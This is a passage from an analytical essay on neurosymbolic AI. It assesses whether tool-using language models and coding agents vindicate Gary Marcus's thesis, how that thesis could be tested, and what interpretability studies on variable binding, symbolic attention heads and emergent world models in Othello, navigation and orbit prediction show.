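| Language model that calls Python | Type 3, or arguably 6 | No | Partly explicit | Yes |
| Coding agent in a harness | Type 2 and type 3 at once | No | Partly explicit, with informal glue code | Yes |
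| AlphaFold | Closest to type 5 | No | Grouped with AlphaGo | Yes |
| DeepProbLog | Type 3 | Yes | Between implicit and formal | Yes |

Everyone accepts DeepProbLog as neurosymbolic, but a language model on its own qualifies only under Kautz's lowest type. The systems that most people use fall between these two, and opinions differ on whether they count as neurosymbolic.

A model that reasons in written steps may write "let x = 3" and use the value correctly ten lines later, but no separate program makes it do so. D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, lists reasoning in written steps among the things neurosymbolic AI should replace. Marcus is more lenient, saying that reasoning models borrow search and repeated attempts from classical AI.

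Python interpreters are harder to classify. Belle and Marcus call code interpreters another neurosymbolic approach in their main text. In a footnote, however, they say it is debatable whether adding a Python interpreter counts "in just the same way" as adding a SAT solver (a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula), and they leave the question open.

A SAT solver receives a description of a problem and works out the answer itself, whereas an interpreter faithfully executes steps the model has already reasoned out and written. This difference lies in how the model uses the tool, because a Python program can itself call a SAT solver. Python also has the variables, instances, bindings and operations that Marcus asked for in 2020, so it is fully symbolic by that standard.

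A coding agent fits two of Kautz's types because it has two layers. The harness is a conventional program that repeatedly calls the language model, much as AlphaGo's search calls its networks. Within each turn, though, the model selects which tools to run. The agent can be classed as a symbolic program with a neural subroutine or as a neural network with symbolic tools, depending on which layer one considers to be in control. Handschuh and colleagues hold that rules must determine each step, and by that principle most of the agent's work does not count as neurosymbolic.

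AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, raises a different problem. Chiatti and colleagues group it with systems that combine learning with tree search, but AlphaFold does not use tree search. Belle and Marcus describe it more accurately as a network whose design includes geometric constraints, and say only that it is "in the spirit" of neurosymbolic modelling. But if built-in geometry makes a network neurosymbolic even in this weaker sense, then so does convolution. The network that solved the copying task and Bengio's preferred approach, deep learning with a little built-in structure, would then both count as neurosymbolic, and the two sides of the 2019 debate would have had little to disagree about.

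### The dispute over vindication

In July 2025 Marcus announced that OpenAI and xAI had vindicated neurosymbolic AI by accident. OpenAI's o3 model could write and run Python code. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a graph of results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. As Marcus read the graph, extra training computation brought diminishing gains, while adding tools brought a large one. He cited the machine learning researcher François Chollet, who had written that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic and that such definitions are "universally accepted". The footnote about Python in a paper Marcus co-wrote soon afterwards suggests that they are not universally accepted.

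The second announcement came in April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, as straight out of classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a post on X, which the aggregator traeai copied, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

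The leaked code cannot support that conclusion. It shows that Anthropic wrote a lot of conventional software around its model, but counting the branches in that software doesn't show what they contribute. To find out, one would have to compare an old and a new model, each in both an old and a new harness. The Grok 4 graph is better evidence because it compares results with and without tools. Marcus also concedes in a footnote that the symbolic part of Claude Code is "a mess", so it is hardly the design advocates of logic had in mind.

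In a Hacker News discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that the article "looks like a surrender to me". The commenter added that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus's side, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Others accused Marcus of replacing his claim that language models are the wrong approach with a weaker one, that they work better with ordinary software. Under the weaker claim, any program that contains a neural network would be neurosymbolic.

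Marcus says he does not regard the companies' use of harnesses and symbolic tools as a failure. In the 2025 article, he replies that he had proposed hybrids all along and that the leaders of the field rejected them.

### What the dated texts show

Marcus is right about the first half of that reply. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) says there is no need to abandon deep learning, which should be "one tool among many", and suggests integrating it with symbolic systems. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) also argues for hybrid models. The 2020 paper already counted AlphaGo as a hybrid, so the generous definition is not new either.

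There is also good evidence that prominent researchers opposed hybrids. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton compared belief in classical symbols to belief in the luminiferous aether, and in 2018 he told a G7 audience that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, and Sutton still thinks that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

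It is less clear that tool use refutes Hinton and Sutton, who objected to people hand-crafting what a machine should learn. Nobody hand-crafts the programs that o3 writes, and a model can also learn when to call a tool, as in Toolformer, a method that Chiatti and colleagues mention. Marcus says that the companies are building this capacity in rather than having the model learn it. That is true of the interpreter, but at most partly true of how the model uses it. A large harness full of hand-written conditions, like Claude Code's, is a better counterexample to Hinton's remark than Python is.

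The critics are right that Marcus's treatment of ChatGPT has shifted. In July 2024, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) presented ChatGPT as the best-known product of a neural approach that would "soon flame out". Yet by Marcus's own later account, OpenAI had begun giving its models a code interpreter in 2023. Marcus therefore used the chatbot as an example of the neural approach in 2024, then cited its use of tools as an example of the neurosymbolic approach a year later. Marcus could answer that ChatGPT often ran without the interpreter, and the 2025 article draws that distinction. Still, an outsider reading the 2024 article would not have guessed that ChatGPT's successors could vindicate Marcus.

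Marcus also claims vindication for only part of the original thesis. The article on Claude Code says that the first of the four steps from 2020, the hybrid architecture, has happened and that the other three will follow. The 2025 article adds that attaching interpreters to language models may not be the right design, and that keeping a language model at the core "may be a mistake". The success of coding agents therefore supports a claim about architecture but adds no support for the larger claim about trust.

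### Can anything count against the thesis?

The thesis that trustworthy AI needs symbols can be tested only if some result could count against it. The response to a recent proof shows how that condition could fail. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Two days later, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, the proof checker Lean and Lean's library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. That may well be a fair account of the proof. But if we credit a hybrid system's successes to its symbolic part and blame its failures on its neural part, no result can count against the thesis.

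The first of Marcus's two defences is that the definition excludes GPT-2 and any other network that works without symbolic tools. That holds only if ordinary code around a network doesn't by itself make the system neurosymbolic, because GPT-2 also ran inside a conventional loop that picked each token and appended it to the text. But Marcus counts the "deterministic, symbolic loop" of Claude Code. A workable boundary would require the symbolic component to do part of the task, such as calculating a result or rejecting a wrong answer, rather than merely keep the network running.

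The other defence is that the thesis led to a risky prediction. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. The prediction could have been wrong, and could still prove wrong if systems become equally dependable at tasks where no program can check the answer.

The claim is harder to test when developers don't disclose how their systems work. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that outsiders could not tell whether the model had produced each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had worked back and forth with Lean. These are different architectures, and only in the second would Lean be part of the search for a proof.

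### What would refute each claim

The thesis becomes testable once its versions are separated and "reliable" is defined. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on the test tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and on an acceptable error rate. Different observations would then count against different versions of the thesis.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Symbolic components make AI more reliable | The same models do equally well without them across a broad range of tasks |
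| Hybrids are the best route | With equal resources, another approach gives more reliable systems on tasks that neither side designed |
| A separate symbolic component is necessary | A network without any solver, interpreter or checker meets the agreed standard |
| Something that works like symbols is necessary, even if a network learns it | Such a network meets the standard, and nothing inside it corresponds to variables, bindings and operations |
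| All four of Marcus's steps are necessary | A system meets the standard without explicit large-scale knowledge or explicit cognitive models, whatever tools it uses |
| Scaling is enough | Larger and larger networks, without tools or new built-in structure, level off below the standard |

The claim that symbols help is the easiest to test, and it already fails in some cases. Handschuh and colleagues report cases from their own measurements in which a language model alone did as well as the hybrid or better. These cases show that adding rules doesn't always help, though a few of them don't refute the claim that it helps in general.

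The claim that hybrids are the best route to trustworthy AI is hard to test because fair comparisons are lacking. Delvecchio and colleagues found that neurosymbolic researchers tend to evaluate a new method on artificial tasks tailored to its features, and judged such tasks unsuitable for comparing methods.

The claim that trustworthy AI needs symbols is hard to test because companies have little reason to build the one system that could refute it, a trustworthy one without symbolic tools. If tools improve a product, companies will include them, so successful hybrids will accumulate whether or not hybrids are necessary. The informative experiment is to switch the tools off and measure how well the system still performs. The claim is even harder to test if it counts symbols that a network learns on its own, because researchers who find no variables inside a network may have looked in the wrong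 way.

If an agent like Claude Code met the agreed standard using only a language model, a harness and ordinary tools, its success would support the claim that symbolic components help. It would also refute Marcus's broader claim that trustworthy AI needs all four steps, unless someone showed that the agent's files and databases amount to explicit knowledge and cognitive models.

Like the thesis, the rival claim can't be tested as it stands. Hinton said in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything, and noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about a thousand times smaller than the human brain, with its 100 trillion connections. Anyone who argues this way can respond to each failure by asking for a larger network. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to name a network size or a date at which they would abandon it if the failures continued.

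Testing the claim also requires a fixed meaning of "scaling". In 2022 Marcus attacked the idea that more training text and more computation would be enough. Developers now also train models by trial and reward and let them compute for longer before they answer. If all of that counts as scaling, and using Python does too, the term becomes as broad as the widest definition of "neurosymbolic". A language model's success with a Python interpreter would then confirm both theories, so it couldn't show which one is right.

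## Whether networks learn to handle symbols on their own

Premise 3 is that neural networks trained on data alone do not reliably learn rules over variables. Many deep learning researchers reply that training produces whatever symbol handling a task requires, so nobody needs to build it in. For years both sides argued from history and first principles. More recently, researchers have tested the question by examining the insides of trained networks and altering the components that seem to handle symbols.

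### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the historical case with four examples. The computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, hand-designed edge detectors gave way to networks that keep only convolution and a few kinds of invariance.

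Sutton sees one pattern in all four. Building in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from methods that turn more computation into better results, which he identifies as search and learning. He also says designers should stop trying to build in things such as space, objects and symmetries, because their complexity is endless. Marcus wants learners to start with frameworks for space, time and causality, so the two disagree directly.

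Marcus and Sutton partly agree about symbols. Searching a tree of legal moves is a symbolic procedure by Marcus's standard, and Sutton counts search among the methods that have succeeded. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program today, combines a neural network with this kind of search. Sutton objects to knowledge that people build in by hand. Such knowledge can greatly reduce the data a system needs. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told the magazine that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects are arranged, and that symbolic techniques cut this to a tenth. Sutton can accept such figures because he expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term. But a trend in chess and speech recognition cannot establish what a network trained on text will learn about variables.

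### Innate, built in or learned

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun objected to symbols themselves. In 2015, they and Yoshua Bengio ended an article in *Nature* by calling for operations on large vectors (lists of numbers, such as a network's activations) to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols. Marcus writes in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that Hinton later compared working on symbols to wasting time on petrol engines when electric ones were obviously the way forward.

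LeCun objects to built-in symbolic rules partly because every module in a network has to be differentiable. Training sends errors backwards through the network, so a small change in a weight must produce a small, calculable change in the output. A rule that either applies or doesn't gives no such signal for adjusting the weights. When *Communications of the ACM* asked whether networks need a specific mechanism for symbol manipulation, LeCun answered "Absolutely not!" and added that humans have no discrete symbols either, only patterns of activity in neurons. The point about neurons proves little, because a laptop has only patterns of voltage and still manipulates symbols when it runs Python. LeCun did want new architectures that can reason, probably by satisfying constraints, and did not mind if others called them neurosymbolic.

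LeCun and Jacob Browning, a philosopher in LeCun's lab, then wrote an essay in the magazine *Noema*. In the passages that Marcus quotes, they accept that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation, but they think a system can learn it, and they warn against mistaking "hurdles for walls". Marcus replies that how a system came to manipulate symbols is one question and how it now operates is another, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He sorts systems into three groups:

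- Some have symbol manipulation from the start, as programming languages do.
- Some start without it but can acquire it from the right data and training.
- Some cannot acquire all of it even with adequate training.

Marcus put the deep learning systems of the time in the last group. As evidence, he noted that Google's Minerva, then the newest mathematical language model, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He had never ruled out learned symbol manipulation, which *The Algebraic Mind* treats as unlikely rather than impossible. The book insists only that something must be innate in any learner, and hardly anyone disputes that, since someone chose every network's architecture and training procedure. The three groups are more useful because they replace a dispute about origins with a factual question about which group today's networks belong to.

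### From SCAN to meta-learning

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained networks to translate simple commands into actions, so that "jump left" became LTURN JUMP. Their data set, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from thirteen words. Fixed rules give each command its meaning. For example, "twice" means doing whatever comes before it two times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads one word at a time.

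When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network translated 99.8% of them correctly. Then they made the test commands differ systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that need up to 22 actions, the best network correctly translated only 20.8% of those that need 24 or more. In another test, the training data included "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but "jump" only on its own. The best score on new commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%.

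A learner with a rule for "twice" that applies to any verb would have no trouble here. The networks instead improved gradually. After training on 8 different combinations with "jump", one network got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. Oddly, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard architecture, a small transformer, and changed the training to meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Each of the 100,000 training episodes had its own randomly generated miniature language, so the network could never rely on what a word had meant before. In each episode, it received worked examples and had to interpret new instructions.

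They then gave the network and 25 people the same test in a language new to both. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "repeat three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when the program sampled from its possible answers, and 100% of the time when the program chose the most probable one. The researchers had deliberately included some human-like errors in the training answers. On the "jump" test from SCAN, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%.

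The network still failed every item in SCAN's test of longer action sequences and every item in three tests of new sentence structures from another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle tasks unlike them.

So neural networks can overcome the "jump" failure. An ordinary network without symbolic parts can learn to use a new word in familiar constructions, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought possible only for a network that implements a symbolic architecture. But a program of explicit rules generated every training episode, so people still supplied the structure, through the training data instead of the architecture. Language models learn mainly from ordinary text, and test scores alone are not enough to tell whether they learn rules from it or only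 imitate the rules' effects.

### Copying a pattern to new tokens

Researchers look inside transformers to see whether they have learned to handle symbols. A transformer keeps a vector for each token in the text, and each layer updates that vector by adding to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" vector at each earlier position. Where the two match, the head brings the earlier position's "value" vector to the current position.

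Induction heads use this machinery to continue a pattern. If the text contained "Zorb Quill" earlier and has now reached "Zorb" again, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Zorb" and makes it more probable as the next token. The procedure is the same whatever the two tokens are. The 1998 copying network, by contrast, had to learn each output's part separately.

Researchers find induction heads by scoring how strongly each head attends in this way, but the score may not show whether a model relies on that head for a task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined three models with about a billion weights each, using prompts that name two people and their cities and then ask where one of them lives. In one model, Pythia, disabling a set of heads chosen by attention pattern, after some filtering, lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 32.8%. In another,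 OLMoE, accuracy did not depend on any set chosen this way. It depended on heads that attend to the preceding token, and fell by 37.6 points when those were disabled.

The better evidence therefore comes from intervening in the model. In ablation, researchers disable a component and see whether the ability disappears. In patching, they run the model on two texts, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

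### Tags that bind

Given a text that places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it does so by adding a tag to each vector. Their equation for the country *a* in pair number *k* is

vector = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) stands for the country and b(k) is a binding vector that depends only on the pair. The person in the pair gets a matching tag, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

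The equation makes a sharp prediction. The average difference between vectors in the second pair and vectors in the first should isolate the difference between their tags. Adding it to one country's vector and subtracting it from the other's should swap the tags, so that the model answers as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Swapping the people's tags as well should put everything back. In LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion weights, the original pairings came out as follows:

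| Intervention | Original answer for first person | Original answer for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors instead | 97–98% | 100% |

This is very close to variable binding in programming, because the tag is the same whichever country it is attached to. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, and tags taken from one task worked in others. They also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different method.

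### Abstraction, induction, retrieval

Binding is only part of following a rule. Yukang Yang and colleagues, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task much like the one that Marcus gave to infants. The prompt shows meaningless tokens in a pattern such as ABA, for instance "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The right continuation is "ks". Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, got 95% of such problems right after two examples. Yang and colleagues trace its answers to three kinds of attention head, working in sequence:

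1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third token of each example with the first two. They pass on which position it matches, in effect the variable A, rather than the token itself.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of variables in the earlier examples to predict that A comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the token that A stands for in the current example, which is "ks".

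To test whether the heads carried variables or specific tokens, the researchers built pairs of prompts that had the same correct answer in different positions. In an ABA prompt ending "ks ixe", the answer is "ks" because it came first. In an ABB prompt ending "ixe ks", it is "ks" because it came second. If the heads carried the token, copying their output from the second run into the first would change nothing. If they carried the variable, the model should now answer with the second item in the first prompt, "ixe", which was right in neither run. Patching the early and middle heads pushed the model towards "ixe". Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas in control runs the researchers had to disable almost every head to get the same effect.

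Of the thirteen models tested, all but the GPT-2 versions solved the task almost perfectly when given ten examples and had all three kinds of head. GPT-2 did poorly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. On this task at least, later networks of the same general type differ from GPT-2, contrary to Marcus's prediction that they would always resemble it.

The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output still contains some information about the particular tokens. But a simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different ones.

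A model can have the machinery without fully using it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families and found them already working before accuracy was high. With a single example, accuracy was 17%, but patching in activations from runs with more examples raised it to 88%.

### Structure as an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, went beyond individual heads and asked how networks store whole structures. Simply adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" loses the order, so "dogs chase cats" would get the same result. Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a remedy in 1990. Each element, or filler, is multiplied by a vector for its role, and only then are the products added:

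encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Suppose A is 1, C is 3, the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). Without W and b, the pair CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3).

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the internal vectors of seven language models, including GPT-2-XL. When they replaced the vectors with the equation's output, the models' behaviour remained largely unchanged. They studied one of the models, GPT-OSS, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also change a network's behaviour by editing a role. Moving "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" made it respond as if the lawyer were the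 clever one. The equation held for combinations missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

The equation describes how a network stores a structure, but not what the network then does with it. In a theoretical treatment of that second question, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky and colleagues (2025) devised a symbolic programming language that can express any computation and showed how to compile its programs into a type of transformer. They note that this result concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

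### Where the learned machinery gives out

Feng and Steinhardt's main tests had two people and two countries. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to twenty pairs, in sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Earlier work suggested that a model answers "Who loves pie?" by finding that pie is in the second pair and returning that pair's person. Patching showed that this method works well near the beginning and end of a long list. In the middle, the position becomes blurred and accounts for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers come from neighbouring pairs.

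The models compensate for this with two other methods. One looks for the word paired with the one in the question, and the other follows a pointer directly to the answer. All nine models tested, which had between 2 billion and 72 billion weights, used this mixture of methods. A computer needs only one method to look up items in its memory, because it can locate address 10 as exactly as address 1.

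Models have more trouble when a binding changes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models texts about objects in seven boxes, with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asked what one box contained. The models gathered the relevant facts only when the question came, rather than updating a record of the boxes as they read. They handled removals by putting a "remove" tag on the object alone, not on the object and its box together, which made the object a less likely answer for every box.

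In the standard test this shortcut gives the right answers, because no two objects have the same name. Tang and colleagues worked out where it should fail and wrote 300 new examples of each kind. The percentages show how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Correct result | CodeLlama, 13 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes it from Box 0 | Hat still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
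| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 | Pill still in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Peach in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first case is something of a trick question, since nobody can carry out the instruction, but any program that stores each box's contents separately would get the second right. Erasing the tag brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which confirms that the tag was the main cause.

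Networks can take shortcuts in arithmetic as well. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, and the leading digits determine its rough size, so a network could get much of an answer right without doing the multiplication. Minerva's trouble with four-digit numbers would be consistent with this, but the evidence from inside models is mixed. According to Tang and colleagues, Mamidanna and others found in 2025 that language models answer multi-step maths questions without computing the intermediate results. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes contrary evidence from Chen and others that discrete internal states appear in models that do multi-digit arithmetic.

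### From possible to dependable

If premise 3 meant that networks cannot acquire variables and bindings, it would now be false. Marcus proposed to Bengio a test that looks for variables, bindings and operations inside a network, and the match so far is good but imperfect. Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence against the claim that symbol machinery must be innate, but also as support for the older claim that reasoning requires such machinery in some form. They add that the transformer's design may help, because it has a built-in way to compare tokens and keeps the keys used to find information separate from the values retrieved. To that extent, the networks did not learn from data alone.

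The evidence is divided, however, on the word "dependably" in premise 3. Binding tags become more faithful as models grow, and the 70-billion-weight model made far fewer removal errors than the smaller one, as Sutton would expect. But it still lost the second pill about a quarter of the time. These error rates come from open models that are weaker than the leading systems of 2026 and that had to answer immediately. Tang and colleagues explain that writing out intermediate steps helps because it breaks the tracking into shorter stretches of text, over which the tags fade less.

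Larger models may well reduce the errors further, but someone still has to find out which ones remain. The standard box test did not reveal the removal problem. Researchers discovered it only because they had found the mechanism and worked out where it would fail. They may have to repeat that work for each new model, since even small models can solve the same binding task with different heads. A programmer who writes x = 3 knows in advance which cases the assignment covers, and a symbolic component offers the same assurance for the operations it performs, provided the network has passed it the right problem.

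## World models, written down or learned

Much of Belle and Marcus's case depends on the claim that reliable answers about objects require world models. A program's world model can be explicit or emergent. An explicit world model consists of states, objects and transition rules that a person can read and edit. Most video games have one. The program stores each character's position, health and possessions, and its rules update those values when the player acts. An emergent world model is structure that researchers can recover from a network's activations, although nobody programmed it in.

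Marcus uses a story to illustrate what a model has to do. At noon a child is alone in a room with a closed jar that contains a cookie. Five minutes later the jar is closed and the cookie is nowhere to be seen. A system with an explicit model could start from the entry "cookie: in jar, 12:00" and the rule that things don't leave closed containers. It could then work out that the child opened the jar and took the cookie, then ate it and closed the jar, though the facts don't determine which of those last two came first. With a little biology, the system could also infer that the cookie is now in the child's stomach, which the story never mentions.

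Marcus treats explicit models as central to reliability because the same rules work for any jar and any child, and he blames GPT-2's mistakes about laundry and frogs on the lack of such a model. Someone can also find and correct a wrong entry in an explicit model. In a footnote on emergent models, Marcus writes that "hair-splitters" might point to internal states that partly correlate with the facts, but that such systems transfer too poorly to new circumstances to support strong claims. So it matters both whether a system has an internal model and whether that model works in unfamiliar cases.

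### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence for learned world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves such as "E6" to predict a legal next move. The training data didn't describe the board or show which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still just 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it.

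They then looked for the board with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network.

To check that the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently, say black instead of white, and let the network continue. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because those positions lay well outside the training data,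 this result is a fair answer to Marcus's footnote, at least for this game.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever moves next, rather than as black or white, as researchers had assumed. With those labels, a linear probe, the simplest kind, was up to 99.6% accurate, against about 75% with colours. Adding a vector was then enough to change a square in the network's representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

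Unlike an ordinary Othello program, however, the network does not always use the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and that this happens more often as the board fills up. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a cruder rule could be enough.

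### Two routes to the same corner

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

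Their own test relies on what a state is. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same things can happen next:

if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are histories, q(s) is the state that history s leads to, and L(s) is the set of continuations possible after s. Conversely, if two histories lead to different states, some continuation must be possible after only one of them, though that continuation may be many moves long. Researchers can check both conditions from a network's outputs alone.

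Vafa and colleagues applied the test to taxi journeys on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. To test robustness, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to the destination.

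| Measure | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same-state score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Different-state score, recall (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
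| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, as a system with a good map would. But replacing one turn in a hundred ruined almost a third of its routes. A navigation program that searches a stored map would have calculated a new route.

The researchers also drew the map that best fitted the random-route network's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether a few errors could explain this, they inserted errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. Still, the network handled detours well, so an incoherent map does not always make a system fragile. The same-state test measures coherence, so reliability needs a separate test.

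The test results for Othello are also mixed. The network trained on random games passes both parts and still plays almost perfectly after forced moves. A second network, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games, treats most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different boards, and it fails as soon as anyone forces a move. The famous result therefore depends on the training data. Random games and random drives reach positions that good players and good drivers avoid. Human writing is probably more like the championship games, because people seldom describe things that nobody would do.

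Language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every three-person puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on the same-state test. When two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted different further clues after each.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer makes the same step from prediction to explanation. They trained one on simulated orbits to predict planets' positions, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it briefly on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance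 between them. A network that had absorbed the law should need few examples to learn the task.

Its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. In Othello, the networks they examined generalised from the set of legal next moves rather than from the board. This is compatible with the earlier probe results, since a network can store a board without relying on it when it learns a new task.

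Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the earlier study encoded positions. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for positions at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly fixed this. A circular orbit read back from the vectors broke up into four clouds of points, and a network can't recover a law about distance without reliable distances.

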